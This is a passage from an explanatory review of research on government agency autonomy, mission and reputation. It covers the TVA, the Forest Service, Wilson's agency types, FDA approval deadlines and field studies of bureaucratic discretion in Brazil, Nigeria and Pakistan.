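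The TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of running the valley from Washington. In farming, these were mainly the state agricultural colleges, which had advisers in the counties. Many of the advisers had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, where better-off farmers had the most influence. The TVA paid the colleges to carry out its fertilizer program, and its own agricultural department shared the colleges' outlook.

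Selznick called this co-optation: an organization brings outside groups into its decisions to win their support, and they gain influence over it in return. Some co-optation is mostly symbolic, as when a committee of farmers hands out fertilizer under the agency's rules and shares the work and the blame but has little power. The colleges got real influence because they and their political allies could have seriously damaged the TVA. Neither side had much reason to publicize the arrangement.

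According to *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands* (Besharov and Khurana, 2012), the support of these groups kept the TVA alive until it had built up its main business, electric power. But the arrangement also led the TVA to defend the interests of fairly prosperous farmers and to oppose conservation policies it was supposed to promote. For example, the TVA at first planned to buy a wide strip of land around its reservoirs and keep it publicly owned. Its agricultural staff disliked public ownership of farmland, and the agency ended up buying much less.

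This could happen without any TVA leader deciding against conservation. Choosing who would distribute fertilizer looked like an administrative detail, but it left the TVA needing the colleges' goodwill, so anyone who proposed a policy on land or soil had to consider what the colleges would think of it. In the model of delegation, supporters protect an agency by raising k, the political damage from overruling it. Selznick's study suggests they can also change b, the outcome the agency wants. If the Food Inspection Office relied on the largest packers to defend its budget, its staff might gradually come to believe that small packers caused most of the trouble.

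This is another reason to think Carpenter was right to emphasize broad coalitions. Pinchot could charge fees to the ranchers who had supported him because he had many other admirers, whereas the TVA's farm program depended on one closely connected set of supporters and could not risk offending them.

Selznick had only one case, though, and could not show that the TVA needed the bargain to survive. In *Power Plays*, Colignon re-examines the agency's history, from the munitions plant to its consolidation as the country's largest electric utility. He explains its development by the political conflicts of the New Deal (President Franklin Roosevelt's reform program) and the maneuvers of the people who fought for control. On this view, treating the TVA as a single organism adapting to its surroundings is misleading, because some people inside it were defeating others.

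The makeup of the TVA's first board gives this view some support. One of the three directors Roosevelt appointed in 1933 was Harcourt Morgan, an agricultural scientist and the president of the University of Tennessee, who took charge of the farm program. The colleges therefore had an ally on the board before the TVA had any record to defend. Part of what Selznick saw as an agency drifting from its mission may have been one faction getting what it had wanted from the start. If so, Roosevelt shares the responsibility, because he appointed that faction's leader.

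### When an organization becomes an end in itself

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), Selznick generalized from the TVA to explain how organizations change. He contrasted an organization, "an expendable tool" for doing a job, with an institution, which people value for its own sake. An organization becomes an institution as it acquires value "beyond the technical requirements of the task at hand." Besharov and Khurana point out that, in practice, most organizations are partly both.

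An agency starts to change from a tool into an institution when its staff handle work that the written rules don't cover. As they use their own judgment, they develop habits, friendships and informal ranks. Over time they come to see their way of working as the right one, and outsiders may become attached to it too. Suppose a private firm offers to do the Food Inspection Office's work equally well for less money. If the office is only a tool, only the people who would lose their jobs have much reason to object. The office has become an institution if doctors and retired inspectors protest that the country would lose something no contractor could replace.

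Selznick thought good leaders should encourage this by defining a purpose that people can believe in and building it into the agency's structure. He argued that an organization with a strong character could also be better at its technical work. But whatever keeps the organization running may come to matter more than the ideals it was supposed to serve. Leaders who think only about efficiency are especially likely to miss this risk, because they see a choice such as the TVA's partnership with the colleges as merely procedural.

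Selznick's account helps explain how an agency acquires goals of its own, which Carpenter considers necessary for autonomy. But one of those goals may be the agency's survival. Politicians would then find it hard to close even a program that had achieved its purpose.

### How headquarters controlled its rangers

In the 1950s, US forest rangers fought fires, managed logging and grazing, and looked after campers, usually far from any superior. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman studied five of them in different parts of the country for *The Forest Ranger* (1960) to find out why the Forest Service had not lost control of its rangers.

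Kaufman first described the forces that might have fragmented the Service. Instructions could get lost or garbled on the way down. Small crews who worked together every day developed their own norms. The rangers had their own preferences, and they lived among ranchers and loggers who wanted favors from them. Even the Service's official philosophy favored decentralization.

Headquarters overcame these forces partly by making what Kaufman called "preformed" decisions. It tried to anticipate the situations a ranger would meet, sorted them into categories and laid down the steps for each. For example, if a rancher asks to graze 300 cattle on land that the Service's rules limit to 200, the ranger only has to recognize that the request is over the limit, because the rules already set the response.

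A ranger could still ignore the rules, so headquarters had several ways to find out. Rangers kept official diaries of their work and sent in regular reports. Inspectors visited, and members of the public could appeal against a ranger's decision. A ranger who secretly let the rancher graze 300 cattle would have had to falsify both the diary and the reports, and hope that no inspector counted the animals and no rival rancher complained. Rangers also moved regularly to new districts, which stopped them from "going native," according to *Administrative Behavior in Public Sector*, from the podcast Talking About Organizations. It also meant that a successor would soon see what they had done.

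The most effective methods changed what the rangers wanted. The Service recruited mainly from one profession, forestry, and looked for people who would fit in. It trained them after they joined and filled its senior posts from within, so an ambitious young forester had every reason to learn how the Service thought. Frequent moves also weakened a ranger's ties to any one town, which left the Service as his most lasting community. Kaufman called the result voluntary conformity: most rangers chose what headquarters would have chosen, and believed in it. (Developers of AI models attempt something similar when they train a model to prefer good conduct instead of only blocking bad conduct.)

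The methods did not always work. Kaufman found that rangers had effectively thwarted three national policies, on regulating private forestry, deliberately burning undergrowth and buying land (Brown and Harris 1992, *The United States Forest Service*). They did so partly because the policies conflicted with their own values. People do not enter organizations "devoid of opinions, values, preferences," Kaufman wrote, and what they believe outside work can survive a great deal of training. The Service may itself have created some of the resistance to burning, since it had taught its rangers to put fires out.

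Kaufman explains how an agency can have the coherent goals that Caughey and colleagues consider part of autonomy, but he says much less about where those goals come from. Headquarters could have used the same manuals, diaries and transfers to carry out the wishes of Congress, the timber industry or its own foresters, and the rangers would have looked equally disciplined in each case.

### What happened when the politics changed

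In *Questioning Kaufman* (2017), the forest policy researcher Fleischman argues that Kaufman gave the Service's internal methods credit that belonged partly to its political situation. Fleischman compared the agency Kaufman had described with the Forest Service of recent years and India's forest departments, which had similar structures but poorer results. He attributes the differences to political context, including how far the public agreed on what forests were for and how much corruption there was.

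In Fleischman's account, the coalitions around an agency use the way it carries out a policy to get results that they could not get only by changing the law or the agency's formal structure. For example, an environmental group that lacks the votes to ban logging in a forest may still be able to challenge one timber sale after another until the local staff stop proposing them. A manual from headquarters does not help the staff much if every decision under it leads to a fight. Kaufman's rangers faced fewer such fights in the 1950s. Tipple and Wellman describe the Service of that time as a relatively closed system, which environmental laws and public participation later opened.

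Kaufman (2017), in *Let's Look Again*, replied that he had set out only to explain how the Forest Service carried out its policies in the field, not to judge them. He also denied having ignored politics. His book discussed the forces that could have divided the Service, including political ones, and described how Pinchot had placed the agency in the Department of Agriculture, away from Interior, where the timber industry was more influential.

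This is a fair defense of the book, but it does not answer Fleischman's main point. All five of Kaufman's districts belonged to one agency in one decade, so national politics were nearly the same for every ranger he studied, and he could not have found out how the same methods would work under different politics. Fleischman's comparison also has a weakness. He reports that the agencies' structures differed somewhat and that politics caused those differences too, so it is hard to tell how much worse the results would have been if only the politics had changed.

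*Understanding India's forest bureaucracy* (Fleischman, 2016) found that successful forestry programs in India seemed to come from foresters' desire to show that they were good at their jobs. Many of the failures came from outside direction, but others came from the foresters' own institutions, which were badly suited to the problems they had to solve.

Kaufman himself warned of "the hazards of managerial success" in his 1960 conclusion, because an agency whose staff all thought alike might have trouble adapting. In the early 1990s the Forest Service invited him to give an update on the book. According to *Kaufman's Paradox* (Iverson 2017), he told his hosts that the strengths of the 1950s had become weaknesses in a less stable society. He had expected readers to be outraged that he had portrayed the Service as engaged in "a type of brainwashing," but they had mostly admired its morale.

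Iverson, an economist in the Service for 29 years, thinks its professionalism protected it from some outside pressure. But he says it also made the staff rigid, and that the interests they thought they had kept out may have captured them. As with the TVA, the staff might not have noticed this happening.

#### Did the rangers' values ever change?

Surveys of the rangers test whether the Service's training had fixed their views permanently. In 1981 Ben Twight and colleagues surveyed 400 district rangers and 57 of the forest supervisors above them. They concluded that the rangers' values were close to those of commercial forest users and strongly at odds with those of environmental groups. They blamed the practices Kaufman had described, which they thought kept people with newer values from being promoted, and saw little prospect of change.

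In 1990, Brown and Harris asked rangers and supervisors 13 of the same questions, and 246 rangers and 70 supervisors replied. One set of questions used a scale from 1 (favorable) to 5 (unfavorable), so an average above 3 meant that the answers leaned unfavorable.

| Proposal | Rangers, 1981 | Rangers, 1990 | Supervisors, 1981 | Supervisors, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produce more wood | 2.35 | 3.91 | 2.21 | 3.99 |
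| Develop more forage for livestock | 2.23 | 3.06 | 2.11 | 3.01 |
| Develop energy and other minerals | 2.08 | 2.84 | 1.96 | 2.74 |

Between 1981 and 1990, rangers' opinion of wood production went from fairly favorable to clearly unfavorable. On another scale, they leaned toward economic growth over environmental protection at the start of that period, but leaned toward environmental protection by the end.

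New recruits can't explain much of this change. The supervisors of 1990 had worked for the Service for almost 27 years on average, so the typical supervisor had joined in the early 1960s and was already an experienced forester in 1981. Either these supervisors had changed their minds or the Service had begun to promote people who had disagreed all along. Either explanation counts against Twight's prediction that nothing would change.

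But the surveys don't show that socialization had stopped working. Rangers and supervisors gave statistically indistinguishable answers to every question in 1981, and again in 1990, after both groups' views had changed a lot. We would expect this if the staff still learned their values from one another. However, the public also became more concerned about the environment in that decade, which could have changed both groups' views in the same way without any influence from the Service.

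Changed values also did not quickly reduce logging. Timber harvests stayed at or near record levels during the 1980s, and employees at a 1989 conference said the agency rewarded loyalty and meeting targets more than care for healthy ecosystems. In the Service's northern Rocky Mountain region, Congress required more timber than the agency's professionals thought the land could sustain. The political scientist Paul Culhane argued that managers had "arguably, no freedom at all" to follow their own values over the pressure of outside groups. But 65 percent of the managers Brown and Harris surveyed rejected the idea that the agency could do little to change the most important policies. They may have overestimated their influence, but they were the people who had to turn national targets into particular timber sales.

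### How vague laws become definite tasks

Congress often gives agencies goals that are too vague or contradictory to simply carry out. The National Forest Management Act of 1976, for instance, set the Forest Service several conflicting goals, and Brown and Harris say the agency had to choose which to pursue and which to ignore. Such choices are central to Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), which draws on studies of the Forest Service, armies, prisons, schools and many other agencies. Wilson argued that when official goals are vague, staff form their own idea of the critical task, and the agency's culture develops around that task.

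Circumstances define the task for some agencies. A police officer who walks into a bar fight has to calm people down before thinking about which laws they have broken. After a few years of this, officers tend to see their job as handling situations, whatever the police chief says about enforcing the law.

Professional training matters more where the work leaves time to think. At the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair competition, lawyers tended to favor cases they could bring to trial fairly quickly, because they were trained for trials and trial experience made them attractive to private firms. Economists preferred large cases about the structure of whole industries. Both groups worked under the same statutes, so the commission's policy depended partly on which profession had more say.

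An agency's first leaders can also shape its mission for decades, because they choose the early staff, who then train the next generation. Wilson's examples include the Forest Service under Pinchot and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) under J. Edgar Hoover.

Wilson did not think outside forces or self-interest alone could explain what officials did. He wrote that agencies are "not billiard balls driven hither and yon" by interest groups, a passage his former student John DiIulio quotes in The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies*. When officials are free to choose, they sometimes act to keep their workload manageable, and sometimes follow their colleagues' expectations or their own convictions.

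When an agency has a strong mission, its staff neglect work that doesn't fit it. Diplomats see their job as talking to foreigners and reporting what they learn, so guarding embassies long had little prestige in the State Department. Suppose a legislature orders the Food Inspection Office, whose inspectors are proud of catching dirty slaughterhouses, to check the accuracy of butchers' scales as well. The office will probably send its weakest inspectors to do it, without anyone deciding to defy the law. The legislature then gets less of what it asked for, though this is not autonomy in Carpenter's sense.

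Different levels of one agency can also understand the mission differently. Wilson distinguished the operators, who do the basic work, from the managers above them and the executives at the top. Donald Kettl's *Bureaucratic Breakdown*, in The Regulatory Review, uses this distinction to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals in the shuttle's rocket motors fail. A NASA manager under pressure to keep to the schedule rejected the warning, and the top executives, who were trying to keep up support for the program, never heard it. The case shows that people who shared a commitment to spaceflight could still disagree about what to do that night, though it is not purely an example of one agency's culture, because the engineers worked for a contractor rather than NASA.

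### What can anyone observe?

A mission's influence on what staff do depends partly on how well anyone can check on them. Wilson sorted agencies by whether managers can observe the work and whether they can observe its results.

| | Results are easy to observe | Results are hard to observe |
|---|---|---|
| **Work is easy to observe** | Production agency, such as an office that pays pensions | Procedural agency, such as an army in peacetime |
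| **Work is hard to observe** | Craft agency, such as an army in wartime | Coping agency, such as a police patrol force |

In a pension office, a manager can count the payments and check that they are correct. The main risk is that staff will neglect whatever the manager doesn't count. In peacetime, army commanders can watch their soldiers train but can't find out how well they would fight, so they tend to insist that everyone follow procedure. In wartime, commanders can see who holds a town but not what each soldier did to take it, so they have to rely more on training and loyalty.

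Coping agencies are the hardest to manage. A police chief cannot see what officers do on patrol and usually cannot tell whether it made the city safer. The chief is then likely to hear about their work mainly through complaints, and officers may come to feel that their superiors will not support them. The officers' own sense of the job strongly influences how they do it, but politicians have little evidence to justify trusting that sense.

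Kaufman's rangers are closest to the craft type, since nobody watched them mark trees for cutting but an inspector could look at the forest afterwards. The diaries and reports also made some of the work itself observable. So an agency's managers can partly change its type by finding new things to record.

Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, argued that citywide crime rates are a poor measure of police performance, because so much else affects them, and that response times and arrest rates may have nothing to do with public order. He suggested that the police pick a problem in a neighborhood, such as a bar with frequent brawls, and measure conditions before and after they try to solve it. They could survey residents, track calls from the address, or pay someone to count drug dealers and panhandlers on the street at set times. This would make the results easier to see.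 It would also change the mission by making officers responsible for orderly streets rather than for arrests, so whoever chooses what an agency measures has some power over its mission.

Researchers have seldom tested Wilson's four types statistically. *Measuring organization* (2013) compared his scheme with two others, using data on air quality and the state agencies responsible for it. It found that the most widely used of the three may be the weakest, and that Wilson's had some advantages over it. This is modest support from a single policy area.

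### Why executives turn down work

Wilson thought agency heads cared more about autonomy than about getting the largest budget they could. In his view, they want a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few angry constituents, and they will often refuse money and staff that come with the wrong sort of task. Many economists have instead assumed that agency heads want the largest budgets they can get, and Henry Miller said much the same of the FDA.

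Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of drug enforcement. The work would have brought him more agents, but it would also have exposed them to bribes from drug dealers, and a few corrupt agents could have ruined the reputation his independence depended on. In the 1920s, the Interstate Commerce Commission likewise asked repeatedly to be relieved of railroad planning, a nearly impossible job that set it up to fail in public.

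Wilson's view explains cases that a simple theory of budget-seeking does not. But, as with esteem at the FDA, the desire for autonomy is hard to tell apart from the desire for money, since an executive who turns down a dangerous task may be protecting next year's budget. The most useful evidence comes from agencies that give up a secure, well-funded program because it doesn't suit them, but such cases are probably rare.

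Turning down work also affects an agency's mission. If executives accept only tasks that resemble the ones their staff already do well, the mission gets narrower and the staff more committed to it. That may improve performance, but politicians then have to find someone else to do the jobs that nobody wants.

### Serving a purpose or replacing it

A mission can help a principal a great deal, because officials who care about the purpose of a law will use their discretion to achieve it. But they may come to care instead about something that once served that purpose, such as a method, a clientele or the agency itself.

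Staff may be committed to a law's purpose or to their usual way of serving it, and the difference is hard to see while both lead to the same actions. Suppose a law tells the Food Inspection Office to prevent food poisoning, and its inspectors come to see regular plant visits as their mission. As long as visits are the best way to prevent food poisoning, the inspectors serve the law by defending them. Then a laboratory develops a cheap test that catches twice as many contaminated shipments. Inspectors whose mission is still to prevent food poisoning will want the test, even though it makes many visits unnecessary. If they oppose it with anecdotes about contamination that only an experienced inspector can smell, they have put preserving the visits ahead of preventing food poisoning.

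By this standard, the TVA both served and betrayed its purpose. Its bargain with the colleges protected the power program that Congress had asked for, but its farm program turned against conservation. The Forest Service is harder to judge because Congress had asked it for timber, grazing, recreation and clean water. The rangers who favored timber in 1981 and those who had turned against more cutting by 1990 could all say they were serving the law. When legislators leave a conflict between goals unresolved, the staff may have no single purpose to betray.

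People who share a mission can also disagree about whether the agency is living up to it. O'Leary's *When a Career Public Servant Sues the Agency He Loves* (2009) describes how Claude Ferguson, a Forest Service official, fought his own agency over off-road vehicles in Indiana's Hoosier National Forest. He broke the norms of conformity that Kaufman had described, but he did so out of devotion to the Service. If an agency teaches its staff to believe in a purpose, some of them may hold their superiors to it.

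Charles Goodsell's *Mission Mystique* (2011) makes the most favorable case for agencies with a strong sense of mission. Goodsell studied six admired agencies, including the National Weather Service, the Peace Corps and the Virginia State Police, and interviewed top executives, retirees and outside critics, among others. He concluded that the agencies' staff were committed to work they thought important, and that this commitment helped attract outside support. In his model, such an agency also has a good reputation, considerable autonomy and a capacity for renewal, so in his view a strong mission need not make an agency rigid.

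Goodsell chose agencies that people already admired, so his study can't show that a strong mission made them good. Success may have raised their morale, or other agencies may have equally devoted staff and poor results. An agency can apparently also do its job well without this kind of mystique. Goodsell considers the Internal Revenue Service, which collects federal taxes, effective and honest, although it lacks the mystique because many people dislike what it does.

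Goodsell also argues that legislators and the public should not second-guess the best agencies, just as patients rarely second-guess an oncologist. He accepts that this could produce overly powerful officials such as Hoover or Robert Moses, who controlled much of New York's road and bridge building for decades, but he thinks the risk is worth taking. The comparison with doctors works best for an agency such as the Weather Service, because almost everyone wants accurate forecasts. It is much less convincing for the Forest Service. A patient and an oncologist both want to cure the cancer, but loggers, ranchers and hikers want different things from the same forest, and a forester's training can't settle which of them should get their way.

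## Do statistics and field experiments support these accounts?

The histories and case studies cover only a few agencies. The results of studies that cover hundreds of decisions or thousands of officials depend less on which cases were chosen, but these studies have to measure reputation and autonomy in numbers. Most test either whether concern for reputation changes what an agency does or whether agencies with more freedom do better work.

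### Which patients get their drugs first

If FDA officials want to protect their reputation, they should work fastest on the drugs whose delay would bring the most criticism. Carpenter tested this in the American Journal of Political Science in July 2002, using the review times of 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved a drug sooner when the disease it treated got more media coverage, and when the richest organization representing the patients had more money. The number of such organizations also affected approval times, though not in simple proportion.

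In the Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), Carpenter said that asthma caused more deaths and hospital stays in the United States than arthritis, but that asthma drugs took longer to win approval. Asthma patients tended to be younger and poorer, while arthritis patients were more often elderly, and older Americans had more money and were more active in politics. The FDA had limited resources, he said, and "the better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results."

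The FDA also tended to approve drugs faster if they treated diseases that kept people in the hospital longer, so officials were not responding only to publicity. Carpenter found this reassuring. He disputed the charge that the FDA favored drugs with large markets. If it did, he argued, it should have approved Viagra or Celebrex 20 to 50 times faster than Gleevec, which treats a rare leukemia, and it had not.

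These results fit the theory but do not isolate the effect of reputation. A rich patient group can also lobby Congress, and an official who hurries because a committee chair called will produce the same review times as one who fears bad press. The results also count slightly against the idea that the FDA is autonomous. Carpenter says an autonomous agency has goals of its own, but an agency that lets the best-organized patients influence which drugs come first is taking some of its priorities from interest groups.

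### What deadlines did to drug reviews

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no effective time limit on its reviews of new drugs. That year Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to review drugs that offered an important advance within six months and the rest within 12 months (10 after 1997). It was supposed to meet these deadlines for nine drugs in ten. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

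Much of the improvement may have come from the extra reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional FDA staff. Whether Congress or the companies paid for the staff seemed to matter much less. This estimate can't hold indefinitely, because the FDA's drug center grew by more than 1,300 people between 1981 and 2005, which at that rate would have cut reviews by about 45 months, more than an average review took in 1991. But it is a reason not to blame every slow review on fear of criticism, since some applications may have been waiting for a reviewer.

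Extra staff can't explain how decisions bunched around the deadlines, though. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data on 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. For the most important drugs, approval in the sixth month was about 17 times as likely after the deadlines began as it had been in the same month before. The increase was only about twofold in the fourth month and 1.5-fold in the eighth. (The article describes these ratios as relative to a common baseline, but its figures for the two periods are reciprocals of each other, so they appear to compare the same month before and after 1992.)

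The pattern is imperfect, because approvals also became much more likely in the seventh and ninth months. The results for ordinary drugs are more persuasive. Their approvals bunched in the twelfth month when the deadline was 12 months, and the bunching moved to the tenth month when the deadline changed to 10 months. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

#### Were the hurried decisions worse?

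In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14 percent of drugs approved close to a deadline later left the market for safety reasons or had a "black box", the FDA's strongest warning, added to their labels, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA objected that the data contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that the study had omitted "four or five" of the warnings, but said that the FDA's records lacked many others.

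The corrected rates were 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline (about 13 drugs) and 5 percent of the 226 others (about 11). A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the FDA's objection did not overturn the result. But the objection did show that the result depends heavily on how a few drugs are classified.

The 2012 article used a larger sample of 337 drugs and controlled for the disease each drug treated, how new it was and its maker's experience. The odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for other drugs. If 5 of every 100 other drugs got such a warning, about 15 of every 100 approved near a deadline would. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are rare and the estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error compatible with a true ratio anywhere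 from about 1.5 to 32.

Perhaps the difficult drugs took longest to review and would have caused problems whenever the FDA approved them. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this possibility by comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before deadlines existed, and got similar results. They could not rule out other differences between the drugs, because approval dates were not random.

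They also had some evidence of how rushing could cause harm. In 2003 FDA staff told government inspectors that they had to rush to finish drug labels at the end of a review, and that the deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. These committees often discuss what a label should warn doctors about, so without their advice an acceptable drug might reach patients with poor instructions.

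#### Why officials hurried

In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter argued that missing any one deadline mainly hurt the FDA's reputation, not its budget. Investors, financial analysts and patient groups knew the date and would complain if the agency missed it, while the harm from a rushed decision was uncertain and might take years to appear.

This fits the earlier account of the FDA's caution well. Outsiders had found delay hard to notice, but a deadline let them see when the agency was late. The same concern for reputation could therefore have made officials slow before 1992 and hasty afterwards. But missing the overall target also put tens of millions of dollars in fees at risk, so the study can't show how much of the hurry came from fear of criticism.

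Congress, drug companies and patient advocates all wanted quicker decisions from the FDA and got them, on a matter the agency had long controlled, so the deadlines are a poor example of politicians deferring to it. In terms of the delegation model, the deadlines reduced the agency's chance to learn what the shock was before it acted. They may also have harmed some of the people they were meant to help. One AIDS advocate, looking back on the campaign for faster approvals, said "We have arrived in hell," because drugs with known toxic effects were reaching patients without good evidence that they worked. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may still have done more good than harm, since patients also got useful drugs sooner.

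### Bad press and welfare fraud

Criticism can also change how much work an agency does. *Responsive Change* (Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2016) studied the Australian government's main agency for delivering social services, particularly its work against welfare fraud. The agency's response to negative media coverage depended on how it was already doing. When one of its outputs was below average, negative coverage led to an increase in that output. The agency's outputs responded differently from its other activities.

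Bad press therefore seems to have had the most effect when the agency had low output to be embarrassed about. Unusually low output tends to recover anyway, so the useful comparison is between weak periods with bad press and weak periods without it. Even if the coverage caused the increase, more output need not mean better work. If newspapers attack an agency for being soft on fraud, it can raise its output by opening more cases against people who made an honest mistake on a form. Wilson's point about what managers can observe also applies to journalists, who can easily report the number of cases but not how many were worth bringing.

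### How do you measure a reputation?

Carpenter's study of approval times measured things that might threaten the FDA's reputation, such as media coverage of a disease, rather than the reputation itself. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's *Selective Performance Response* measured an agency's reputation by the tone of its press coverage. This measure is very useful because tone changes over time, so researchers can see whether the agency's behavior changes afterwards. But newspapers are only one audience, and an agency can get terrible coverage while the scientists or firms that regularly deal with it still think highly of it.

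Researchers can measure an agency's reputation directly by surveying people. Lee and Van Ryzin (2019), in *Measuring Bureaucratic Reputation*, developed a set of questions for citizens, and Overman, Busuioc and Wood (2020), in *A Multidimensional Reputation Barometer for Public Agencies*, developed a set for the people and organizations that deal with an agency. Both drew on Carpenter's distinction between reputations for performance, technical skill, procedure and morality. A researcher could use such questions to find out whether people who trust the Food Inspection Office's laboratory also think the office treats small packers unfairly.

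Surveys of this kind are hard to interpret because most citizens know very little about most agencies. Someone who has never heard of the Food Inspection Office may still give it four out of five because food inspection sounds like a good thing. The surveys also measure how favorable people's beliefs are, but not what people would do about them. In a budget fight, two hundred doctors who will call their representatives may help an agency more than a million people who mildly approve of it, because politicians can safely ignore an opinion that voters don't act on.

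*A Dynamic Measure of Bureaucratic Reputation* (Bellodi 2023) covers far more agencies. It uses what legislators say to score the reputations of 465 public bodies in the United States and Britain over about 40 years. Its method, word embedding, represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. An agency whose name often appears in the same contexts as words of praise therefore scores higher than one that legislators mention alongside failure and waste.

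Bellodi found that members of the governing party thought better of agencies than other members did, and that this gap was smaller for independent bodies. This is relevant to Carpenter's condition that an agency must have support across party lines, because many agencies seem to lose part of their good reputation when the opposition wins an election.

Legislators' speeches come closest to measuring what matters for deference, since legislators are the people who would have to defer. But speeches also have the most serious drawback as a test, because legislators praise agencies that do what they want. An agency that simply obeyed them would have a high score and face no interference, which is also what Carpenter's theory predicts for an autonomous agency. A legislator may also praise an agency in public only because they privately dread a fight with its supporters.

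### Fukuyama's curve

The other group of studies examines whether giving officials more freedom makes government work better. Fukuyama (2013), in *What Is Governance?*, proposed that this depends on how capable the officials are. By his definition, an agency has more autonomy when politicians give it fewer and more general mandates. This is closer to discretion than to autonomy in Carpenter's sense.

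Fukuyama suggested that a plot of the quality of government against autonomy would look like an upside-down U. With no autonomy, officials have to follow detailed rules even when the rules make no sense, or politicians fill every post with their friends. With complete autonomy, officials choose the goals as well as the methods. His examples are the militaries of Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second, which were very capable organizations and took over foreign policy from the politicians.

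The best level of autonomy depends on an agency's capacity, which includes its resources and how professional its staff are. A 400-item checklist would distract experienced veterinarians at the Food Inspection Office from problems such as a blocked drain, but it would be useful if the staff were the governor's relatives, since some of them would otherwise sell certificates. Fukuyama therefore thought that the United States generally needed fewer rules, while Nigeria and China had given officials more freedom than their capacity justified. In India, he thought the office that auctioned the radio spectrum, which had just been through a scandal, needed stricter rules, while the Hyderabad water authority needed relief from politicians' conflicting demands.

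This explains why advisers could sensibly tell poor countries to restrict their officials and rich countries to trust theirs. But Fukuyama was proposing a hypothesis, and he drew the curves and placed the countries on them without data. The hypothesis is also too easy to defend, because it can fit either result. If an agency does better after politicians give it more freedom, a defender can say it had too little autonomy before, and if it does worse, that it already had enough or too much. A test has to measure capacity separately and use it to predict the best level of autonomy.

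### What Brazilian officials reported

Bersch and Fukuyama tried to do this in Brazil in a later article, *Calibrating Autonomy*. Some Brazilian federal agencies are excellent and others are very weak, so researchers can compare agencies of widely differing capacity within one country. According to the CDDRL summary, the study combined a 2018 survey of more than 3,200 federal officials with administrative data on over 326,000 officials in the country's 95 most important agencies. It measured capacity by resources, salaries, career length and the share of staff in expert or core careers.

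The article tested independence from politicians and discretion under laws and procedures separately. An independent official can give a garbage contract to the cheapest reliable firm instead of to a politician's ally. An official with discretion can send an extra truck when garbage piles up on one street, but too much discretion might make the collection schedule unpredictable.

Officials who thought their agency was more independent also rated its work more highly, and the relationship was roughly linear. As Fukuyama expected, quality was lower where discretion was either lowest or highest. Capacity affected both relationships. The results held after the study controlled for officials' party membership, whether they were political appointees (about 60 percent were), and their agency's size and budget.

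The main weakness is that the same officials reported both how free their agency was and how good it was. An official who is proud of her agency may describe it as both excellent and free from political control, while a colleague who has just missed a promotion may rate it low on both. Such answers would produce a rising line even if independence had no effect on quality, so the result for independence is hard to interpret. The curve for discretion is somewhat more convincing, because pride or resentment would be more likely to produce another straight line than to lower the ratings given by officials who reported the most freedom.

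Brazil's politics may also matter. Its presidents govern through coalitions of many parties, so an agency without independence may have several parties pulling it in different directions. Independence might be worth less in a country where one party governs and wants its agencies to succeed.

### Projects in Nigeria and purchases in Pakistan

Two studies measure agencies' work without relying on officials' opinions of it. *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery* (Rasul and Rogger 2018) used independent engineers' assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, and surveyed officials in the 63 organizations responsible about how their organizations were managed. Project completion rates were 18 percent higher where officials had one standard deviation more autonomy, which is roughly the difference between an average organization and one with more autonomy than five-sixths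 of the others. A one standard deviation increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with completion rates that were 14 percent lower.

Rasul and Rogger think monitoring may have done harm because officials had several tasks and the incentives covered them badly. For example, an engineer who is rewarded for filing reports on time may work on the reports and neglect the well she is supposed to dig. But better organizations might also choose to trust their staff more, in which case autonomy would partly reflect good management rather than cause it.

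*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, that deals with that problem. The experiment involved 600 officers in 26 districts who bought everyday supplies such as paper and pens for public offices. Government accountants normally had to approve their purchases and could hold them up. Working with the provincial government, the researchers randomly assigned officers to get more authority over purchases, bonuses for good performance, both, or neither.

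Giving officers more authority without bonuses cut the prices they paid by about 9 percent, with no loss of quality. The savings were larger where the accountant tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they worked where the accountant was prompt. This makes sense, because an officer who is waiting for someone else's signature can't do much to earn a bonus.

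Both results are hard to reconcile with Fukuyama's view that weak states should restrict their officials. He used Nigeria as an example of a country with too much discretion, yet Nigerian organizations whose officials had more freedom finished more projects. The results don't refute the curve, since these organizations may have had too many rules even though the country as a whole had too few. But they suggest that we shouldn't assume a rule against corruption helps just because officials are badly trained or poorly paid. In Punjab, taking some power away from the accountants who were supposed to protect public money saved money.

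The savings also depended on who checked the purchases. The Punjab accountants were delegates too, and they lost little if an office paid too much for its paper. Giving the officers more authority might have been a mistake if the accountants had been quick and careful. The purchases were small, and an officer buying a bridge would have many more opportunities to steal.

### The evidence on deference

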